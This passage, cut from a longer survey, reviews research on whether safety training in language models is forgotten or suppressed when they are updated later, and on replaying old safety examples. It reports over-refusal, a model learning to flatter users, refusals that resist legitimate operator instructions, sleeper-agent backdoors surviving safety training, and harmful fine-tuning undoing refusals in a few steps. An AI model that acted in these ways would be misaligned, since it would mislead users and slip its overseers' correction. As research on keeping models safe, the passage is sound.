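The second term rewards the model for continuing to predict the kind of text it learned from before RLHF. A larger γ gives this term more weight, and setting γ to zero leaves ordinary RLHF. The term was meant to repair declines on public language tests, according to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). People preferred the model's answers to GPT-3's both with and without this term, so mixing in old text did not cancel out what the model had learned from the feedback.

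*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared this kind of replay with several alternatives. The researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pre-training data, on HH-RLHF. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Its common-sense scores improved at first and then fell.

The simplest effective remedy was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

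averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

An α of 1 keeps the RLHF model unchanged, and smaller values restore more of the earlier one. Averaging gave a better compromise between reward and old abilities than nearly every other method, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed data were four times the size of the RLHF data. All the methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward.

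The poor result for replay in the alignment-tax study is not a good reason to discard old human feedback. Replay was at a disadvantage in that study because even the largest sample covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Old feedback is a far smaller dataset, so a developer can replay a much larger share of it. In the COPR experiment, storing 1–2% of earlier preference data prevented a substantial part of the forgetting.

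More recent experiments suggest that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the training method, and that reinforcement learning need not cause much of it.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For each subject, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of the model's own answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare each method's best trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. Scores on older tests barely changed as the model learned through reinforcement learning, but they fell as the new skill improved through supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

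The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers on the new task had changed. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

For example, suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly with full working 40% of the time, correctly with a bare number 10% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer might change these figures to 76%, 19% and 5%. Both kinds of correct answer become 1.9 times as common, and the divergence is 0.83. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer key of bare numbers might produce 5%, 90% and 5%. The model is just as accurate as after reinforcement learning, but the divergence is 1.76 because it has also mostly stopped showing its working.

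The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image test, where the researchers could run training to completion, and 71% in the language models. In the image test, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, even when the researchers gave more importance to weights that mattered for the old task. This fits poorly with an explanation based mainly on sharpness and distance.

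In the image test, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the smallest change in the model's behaviour. They concluded that reinforcement learning has an advantage because it uses on-policy data. This training can only reinforce answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's starting point.

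They tested this with two more methods on the science questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers and caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. The other trained it on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, much as DPO does, and caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from incorrect answers was therefore not the reason GRPO preserved older skills.

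Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, then measured the average drop on other tests. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger Llama model:

| New task | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
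|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means the average improved. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama was trained to follow instructions. Training on answers generated once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it, and takes much less computation than generating new answers at every step.

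Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, one small Llama model changed more when it learned from another model's answers than from its own, yet forgot less. In a simple simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the desired behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* used rejection sampling, drawing new answers from the current model in each round. This should have been close enough to on-policy training to limit forgetting, but the model still lost much of its earlier ability. The reward came from a model of human preferences, whereas the two newer studies used tasks with checkable answers. This difference may have contributed to the loss, though the models and the amount of training also differed.

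Neither of the newer studies establishes that reinforcement learning preserves safety. Shenfeld and colleagues tested truthfulness, knowledge, reasoning and coding, but not responses to harmful requests. Chen and colleagues averaged the results of five tests, including two safety tests, but did not report the safety results separately. Llama's average fell by 3.4 points after it learned to follow instructions, which could reflect a small decline on every test, or a 17-point decline on one safety test and no change on the other four.

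### Fresh feedback that still includes some safety judgements

Updating a chatbot on human feedback is usually a milder change than the fine-tuning these models received. The new data mostly concern conversations like those the chatbot already has, and annotators often judge answers that it wrote itself. Some of their judgements will be about safety. If 250 refusals could remove a third of the harmful answers caused by training on Alpaca, a steady supply of safety judgements should help considerably to preserve a chatbot's general tendency to refuse. Attack success rates of 30% or 40% are therefore probably much too high as estimates for an ordinary monthly update.

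The protection is likely to be weaker for faults that the new feedback doesn't cover. One month's safety feedback might contain hundreds of examples about malware and none about a rare combination of drugs. Losses were uneven across Qi's categories of harm and Ung's demographic groups, so it is risky to assume that training on one kind of safety problem will protect the model's answers to another.

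Losses could also add up over repeated updates. The experiments above had between one and four stages of new training, while a live model may go through dozens. If each weekly update removed 2% of what remained of a particular correction, about 35% would be left after a year, unless training on new complaints restored it.

The training method also matters. Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers should disturb unrelated behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning on answers written by someone else. DPO could fall on either side, depending on whether the preference pairs contain the model's own recent answers or old ones from elsewhere. Old preference pairs become less on-policy as the model changes, so training heavily on them to retain old feedback could itself cause some forgetting. This is a reason to use a small, carefully chosen set.

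On-policy training can't protect a model from a reward that favours the wrong answer. If users reward flattery, as they may have done in the GPT-4o episode, a model trained only on its own answers can still learn to flatter them.

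## Whether trained-out behaviour is erased or only suppressed

A model's attack success rate can rise after an update for several reasons, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which one applies. The original behaviour may have returned, so that a chatbot again recommends a double dose of warfarin. Training may have introduced a new fault. Or the model may still detect harmful requests but no longer reliably refuse them. These problems need different repairs, and people who worry about dropping old feedback usually have only the first in mind.

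Fine-tuning can also create new faults. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which evaluated over a million answers, found that this appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has mastered the coding task. A developer who saw only the worse safety score might blame the dropped feedback when the cause was too much training on the new data.

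A developer who keeps old checkpoints can tell a returning fault from a new one by asking the same questions of the version before the correction, the version just after it and the current version. If the old fault has returned, the current model's bad answers will resemble those of the version before the correction. If the fault is new, neither older version will show it.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still recognised harm after fine-tuning. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage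 points.

Some versions of the model had lost the habit of refusing harmful requests but could still distinguish them from harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, probes separated the two as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the model began its answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

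A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation measured at the end of the request, so recognition may be slightly less intact than the main result suggests.

This test wouldn't help with the warfarin question, because that request is harmless. A rough equivalent would be to ask the model directly whether it is safe to take a double dose after missing one. If it answers no but still tells users to take two tablets, it still has the knowledge but no longer applies it.

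### Safety in the first few words

One reason refusals are easy to lose may be that safety training changes so little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. When they sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took base models, which had no safety training, and made their answers begin the same way. The table shows how many of the answers were harmful:

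| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Once the model starts an answer with a refusal, it usually continues refusing, because that is what follows such openings in the text it learned from. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect just by making those openings more likely. Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions token by token on harmful answers and found that they differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

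They suggest that ordinary training methods encourage this. Annotators rarely write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the model has few such examples to imitate. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuations that would be penalised, much as the game-playing agents stopped visiting the places where disasters happened.

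If a refusal depends on a few opening words, later training can undo it by changing only those words. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. This should make a refusal harder to undo, though the measurement does not show how long the effect would last through later updates.

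The explanation fits refusals better than it fits specific corrections. A model can refuse many different harmful requests with the same stock apology, but the warfarin answer has to include the right recommendation, which a standard opening can't supply.

### A pull back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose as a more general cause that further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards what it learned in pre-training. They treat a language model as a text compressor. A compressor saves space by giving likely text a short code. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, the token needs about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Learning to predict text better therefore means learning to compress it better.

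A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. It does best overall by fitting large datasets well at the expense of small ones. Ji and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that when a developer adds a little new data, the fit to each existing dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

loss of fit × size of dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model has 1,000 times as much pre-training data as safety data, training on new data will damage its fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

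The proof assumes that the model trains on all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages, and the old safety data are usually absent from the later stages. The theorem is a reason to expect safety training to be fragile, but it does not predict how much safety a model will lose in a real update.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for a rebound by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to near the pre-trained state. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews.

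They also found that models returned to earlier behaviour more easily than they moved on to later behaviour. They fine-tuned models on three successive portions of data and saved a checkpoint after each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers, although some of the differences were tiny.

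The rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, safety fell more steeply at first in the larger ones and then levelled off more. More pre-training had the same effect in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Today's chatbots are much larger and are trained on much more text, so if the trend continues, their safety training could be even more fragile. But larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the larger ones here may simply have learned the unsafe behaviour faster.

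Training on unsafe answers is also very different from dropping old feedback, which merely stops reinforcing the safe ones. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to that situation. They first showed that the rebound works in both directions: models that had learned to misbehave lost most of the misbehaviour after a few steps of ordinary training. They then derived a formula for the pull on a model's safety. In its simplest form, it is

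pull = −*p* × *C*(safe) + (1 − *p*) × *C*(unsafe)

Here *p* is the probability of a safe answer, and *C* measures how alike the answers within each group, safe or unsafe, are, from near 0 if they vary widely to 1 if they are identical. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings, which makes *C*(unsafe) 0.1. The pull is about −0.95 if every safe answer opens the same way, but only −0.09 if the safe answers also have ten equally likely openings.

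To test this, the researchers trained models on four sets of safety data, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more uniform data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used the Alpaca dataset, which is unrelated to safety. A developer who expects to drop safety feedback later therefore has a reason to collect varied answers at the start. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models, so it is unclear whether RLHF follows the same formula.

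### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge intact

A model can fail at an old task without having lost what it knew. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, not its agreement with human values.

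Their clearest evidence comes from a model that learned facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then learned to answer questions about them. When the researchers next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained after its first 150 steps on the new people, and 96% when retrained at the end of that training. Almost all the facts had survived, even though the model appeared to have forgotten them.

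*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects spurious forgetting to shallow training. If the ability to do a task depends on the first few tokens of an answer, one small change can disrupt it and another can restore it.

Some forgetting is permanent, however. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how permanent and recoverable forgetting combine. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then only on new people whose answers resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on group A, and then slowly and permanently declined.

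Early in the new training, all the new facts pushed the model's internal representations in a common direction. This favoured answers like those in the new data and suppressed the rest, but it left the old facts in the same positions relative to one another. Subtracting this common shift removed the collapse. Each old fact also moved slightly in its own direction, and these movements accumulated into the lasting decline. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly from the start, with no collapse or recovery.

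This distinction could matter a lot for old feedback. Refusing is a habit that applies to thousands of requests, so a shift shared across them could hide it quickly, and a little training could bring it back. The warfarin correction is more like a single fact. It might fade more slowly, but practice at refusing other requests wouldn't restore it. Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than preferences, so applying their result to corrections is a plausible guess.

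### What fast recovery implies

Refusals can return after training on very few examples. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to be unconditionally obedient, which reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used one example, selected from 10,000 candidates. In three models damaged by harmful fine-tuning, training on that example reduced attack success rates from 98.5% to 0%, from 99.1% to 16.4% and from 99.1% to 10.3%. Each final rate was slightly below the model's rate before the harmful fine-tuning.

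The damage can be just as easy to repair when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates from near zero to as much as 85.7%, and training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Even without further training, a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a signal favouring refusal still grew as information passed through the model's layers, but a signal favouring compliance overtook it.

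For general refusals, then, dropping old feedback may be an easy mistake to fix. A developer who notices the loss can run a short round of safety training instead of repeating the original, which might have used over 100,000 examples. If the old examples are gone, annotators can write a few new ones.

Fast recovery doesn't prove that any of the original training survived. A base model with no safety training already behaves fairly safely if its answer opens with a refusal, so it might also learn to refuse from a handful of examples. A fairer test compares how quickly models recover when they had different amounts of the original training but now perform equally badly. Huang and colleagues retrained checkpoints whose safety had fallen back to the base model's level. Those with more of the original safety training recovered faster, so some trace of it had survived.

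Bad behaviour can also survive the training that suppresses it, and later return. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), just 40 good examples sharply reduced a model's misalignment, but the researchers could then misalign it again. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of harmful training brought back misbehaviour that corrective training had apparently removed.

A quick repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. Standard tests should catch a general loss of refusals before release, whereas developers would probably learn of a lost correction about warfarin only from users' complaints. A new preference pair takes minutes to write but doesn't help people who have already followed the bad advice.

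### Behaviour that lasts

Some trained behaviour survives extensive further training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model's training text included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well. In test scenarios, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without the documents. Both models then went through the same post-training, with over two million conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the second 34%.

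The documents worked about as well when the researchers added them only in a final stage of a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text the model had already been trained on. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Ji's argument, in which small datasets lose their influence fastest. But the post-training included many safety examples, which may have helped preserve the effect. The influence of extra documents also didn't always persist. A model trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly ended up less misaligned after post-training than the model with no extra documents.

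Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested persistence against a direct attempt to undo it. They trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the training data to reward traits such as honesty and caution. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a version from before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

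| Test | Version before reinforcement learning | Version trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The training did much more to stop the damage from spreading than to protect the medical advice itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the two versions differed in more than the good-trait data, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

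Unwanted behaviour can be equally persistent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o made misaligned by training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time on a standard set of questions. When the researchers added an instruction that set up a coding task, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar results from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training designed to remove it.

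In these cases, the later training seems to have missed the circumstances in which the model misbehaved, so it did little to counteract the behaviour. Refusals are much more vulnerable, because even harmless examples of compliance can weaken them. The breadth of the original training probably also matters. Tice's documents and Jagadeesh's conversations covered a wide range of situations, whereas the refusals Huang trained with fixed templates faded fastest. Even refusals don't always weaken, though. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some safety decisions persisted when a legitimate operator gave instructions to change them, and that fine-tuning sometimes made them harder to change.

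The warfarin correction, like a sleeper agent's trigger, applies only rarely, so little later training would deal with it directly. But it is less isolated than a trigger, because a question about a missed dose resembles many other questions about medicines. Training on those could either preserve the correction or erode it.

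## Replaying old safety examples: how much it restores and what it costs

In the experiments on preference data, mixing a few percent of the old examples into later training prevented much of the forgetting. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested whether replay also preserves safety, measuring both attack success and over-refusal.

### Three tasks and 500 safety examples

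The researchers trained two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They tried all six possible task orders.

The replay versions added the same 500 safety examples to every task, making up about 9% of the training examples. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, paired with helpful answers to discourage over-refusal. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones it already answered.

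The examples came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, not from the feedback that Mistral AI and Meta had originally used. The experiment therefore tests whether general safety training protects a model, but not what a developer would regain by restoring the exact records it had dropped.

Replay can work in two ways, and the study's main contribution is to separate them. Training minimises

loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × mismatch

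The task loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the new task's correct answers. The replay loss is the same measure for the stored answers to the safety examples. The mismatch is the average squared difference between the original and current models' raw scores for every possible next token on the safety examples. The researchers ran the original model on each example first and saved its scores.

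Setting α and β both to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Setting only β to 1 gives supervised replay, setting only α to 1 gives output matching, and setting both to 1 combines the two methods.

Suppose the original model refused a certain harmful request 60% of the time, and new training has lowered this to 30%. Supervised replay pushes the rate towards 100%, because the stored answer is a refusal, while output matching pushes it back towards 60%.

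### Attack success in six orders

The researchers measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests. Averaged over the six orders, ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. With both kinds of replay, the averages were 7.4% and 1.1%. The table shows the rates at the end of each sequence:

| Order of tasks | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, both kinds | Llama, no replay | Llama, both kinds |
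|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |

Without replay, both models ended up least safe when they trained on the science questions last. The damage from these questions depended on what the model had already learned, since Llama's rate was only 10.4% when it trained on them alone. With replay, the order of training hardly affected safety.

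The rate could also fall from one task to the next. In the last order in the table, Mistral's rate without replay was 72.9% after the second task and 57.9% after the third. A developer who compared only those two versions might conclude that updates were making the model safer, even though it was still less safe than the original.

This kind of erosion can happen even when the subject stays the same. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on three successive portions of the code data, a third as much data in total, attack success still rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

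### More refusals of harmless requests

Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before the experiment began. Supervised replay taught it to refuse requests that it used to accept, so replay improved the model's safety rather than only preserving it. Replay also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

The researchers measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful: 250 from a test called XSTest and 500 from a harder one, OR-Bench-hard. The figures below are averages over three of the six orders:

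| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
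| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

After supervised replay, the model complied with harmful requests 51 points less often than the original Mistral, but refused hard-to-recognise harmless requests 53 points more often. On XSTest, where the harmless requests are easier to recognise, it refused them only 23 points more often. The model seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the difference is clear, while refusing far more of the difficult requests, whether or not they are harmful.

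Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect. As Llama complied with more harmful requests, its refusals of the harmless requests in the harder test fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. Some of the apparent loss of safety is therefore a general shift towards answering. A developer who measured only attack success would miss how often the original Llama refused harmless requests.

Output matching kept both models close to their original behaviour, which was better for Llama's attack success rate than for Mistral's. The effects of the two kinds of replay don't add up when they are combined. Supervised replay lowered Mistral's attack success by 68.6 points on its own, but by only 39.6 points when added to output matching, because output matching also kept the model close to its original, less safe behaviour.

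These differences are much too large to come from details of the training procedure. The replay versions took about 10% more training steps than ordinary fine-tuning, so the researchers also ran ordinary fine-tuning with the extra steps and with the safety examples present but ignored. This changed average attack success by at most 3.3 points. The contrast between supervised replay and output matching also held across three random seeds for one order and in a smaller test on a third model, Gemma 2 9B.

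Scores on the new tasks would not have revealed the over-refusal. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions. A developer who checked only those scores and the attack success rate might consider supervised replay a complete success.

Changing the mix of stored examples can reduce unwanted refusals. The researchers tested Mistral with both kinds of replay and a store of 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, in two of the orders. In one order, refusals on the harder test fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, refusals fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. That seems a good tradeoff for many chatbots, though two runs on one model can't establish the best ratio.

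Over-refusal can also return when a developer restores safety without replay. SafeLoRA, one such method, adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning, guided by how the model's original instruction training changed its weights. At one setting, it lowered Llama's average attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals on the harder test from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original Llama was safer and more over-cautious than the fine-tuned one, and SafeLoRA moved the model part of the way back on both measures. The same setting did not make Mistral safer.

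### Why the refusal direction is a poor substitute for testing

If developers could check a model's safety by looking at its internal numbers, they wouldn't have to run so many tests after each update. One candidate is the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones:

refusal direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

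Earlier research found that removing this direction from a model's internal states nearly eliminates its refusals. One might therefore expect a model to stay safe if later training doesn't change the direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each trained model's direction and the original one, where 1 means the two point the same way.

For Mistral, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.72 after supervised replay, so it had moved by about the same amount in both cases. But attack success was 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% after supervised replay. Output matching left the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98, but attack success was still 46.7%.

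The researchers also removed each model's current refusal direction. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after output matching, but only 6% after supervised replay. Llama still refused nearly all harmful requests, so its refusals must have come to depend on something that this one direction doesn't capture. The removal test used only 60 requests, and the researchers looked at a single layer of each model, so a different layer might give a clearer picture. For now, developers have to test a model's answers to find out whether replay has worked.

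### Replaying the data that made the model safe

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) replayed examples from the model's own safety training, which the researchers had carried out themselves. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code, using ordinary fine-tuning or one of six methods from research on continual learning.

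Three of the methods store some of the old safety examples. DER is the output matching described above, except that the saved scores come from the newly safety-trained model. Refresh Learning trains on the stored answers and adds a brief "unlearning" step before each update to prevent the model from memorising them. A-GEM uses the stored examples to check each update. Let *g* be the change in the weights that the new task calls for and *s* the change that the safety examples call for. If the two conflict, meaning that *g* · *s* is negative, A-GEM replaces *g* with

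*g* − (*g* · *s* / ‖*s*‖²) × *s*

For a model with only two weights, if *g* is (3, −1) and *s* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The first weight is still updated, but the change to the second weight, which would have damaged the model's safety, is removed.

The other three replay no old examples. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. LwF keeps the model's internal states on the new task's data close to those of the safety-trained model. MagMax merges the weight changes from the two stages of training afterwards. The table gives the attack success rate after each task, averaged over three sets of harmful requests:

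| Method | Replays or checks old examples | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER | Yes | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| EWC | No | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF | No | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

The three methods that stored old examples all kept attack success below 2%, but the models learned the new skill somewhat less well. The model trained with DER, for example, solved 22% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is some of the strongest evidence that keeping old safety data prevents erosion. The test was not ideal, because the safety data were written answers for the model to imitate, not human preferences, and each method changed more than the data.

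Output matching looks far more effective here than it did for Mistral in the previous study, probably because this model had just learned to refuse. Matching an earlier version's outputs can restore that version's level of safety, but there is no reason to expect it to exceed that level.

LwF did surprisingly well without old examples, but not when a fifth of the new data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with harmful answers mixed into the new data. When these made up a tenth of the data, attack success was 2.7% with LwF and 2.3% with DER. When they made up a fifth, it was 55.6% with LwF and 3.5% with DER. Stored examples may therefore matter most when new feedback contradicts the earlier safety training, as users' ratings may have done in the GPT-4o episode.

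In the version with 10% harmful data, over-refusal averaged across three tests was about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, between 1.4% and 3.0% with LwF, and between 8.9% and 16.1% with DER. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved some over-refusal that came from the original safety training.

### How many examples are enough

Replaying very few old safety examples can be enough to preserve general refusals. Alssum and colleagues normally stored 250 examples for the mathematics task, but also tested smaller numbers. In the version where a tenth of the data was harmful, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time with DER and 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty examples are 1% of the size of the new task's data and 0.5% of the original safety data.

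Repairing a model after the damage takes even fewer safety examples. Guo and colleagues found that 10 brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In *Safety at One Shot*, a single selected example was enough to repair models fine-tuned on harmless conversation summaries. It lowered attack success from 30.9% to 0% for Llama 3 8B and from 45.2% to 18.5% for a Mistral model, which was at 23.6% before fine-tuning. More examples made the models barely safer and lowered their scores on a new task.

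But a small number isn't always enough. In Qi's Alpaca experiment, even 1,000 safety examples left GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe than it had been. The model, the examples and the training method all differed from those in the other studies, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado never varied how many examples they stored, so their results don't show whether fewer than 500 would have been enough.

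A small random sample of old examples would probably miss rare corrections, such as the warfarin pairs. None of these studies tracked individual corrections, so their results apply only to refusing harmful requests in general. To keep known faults from returning, a developer would need to store at least a few examples for each.

A model that replays the same small store of safety examples for years might also memorise the stored answers without staying safe on other requests. In the three-task experiment, the model went through each safety example nine times, three times per task. With weekly updates and three passes per update, it would go through each one 156 times in a year. Drawing a different sample from a larger archive for each update would reduce the risk of memorisation, which is a reason to keep far more old examples than any single update requires.

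### Choosing examples or adding more

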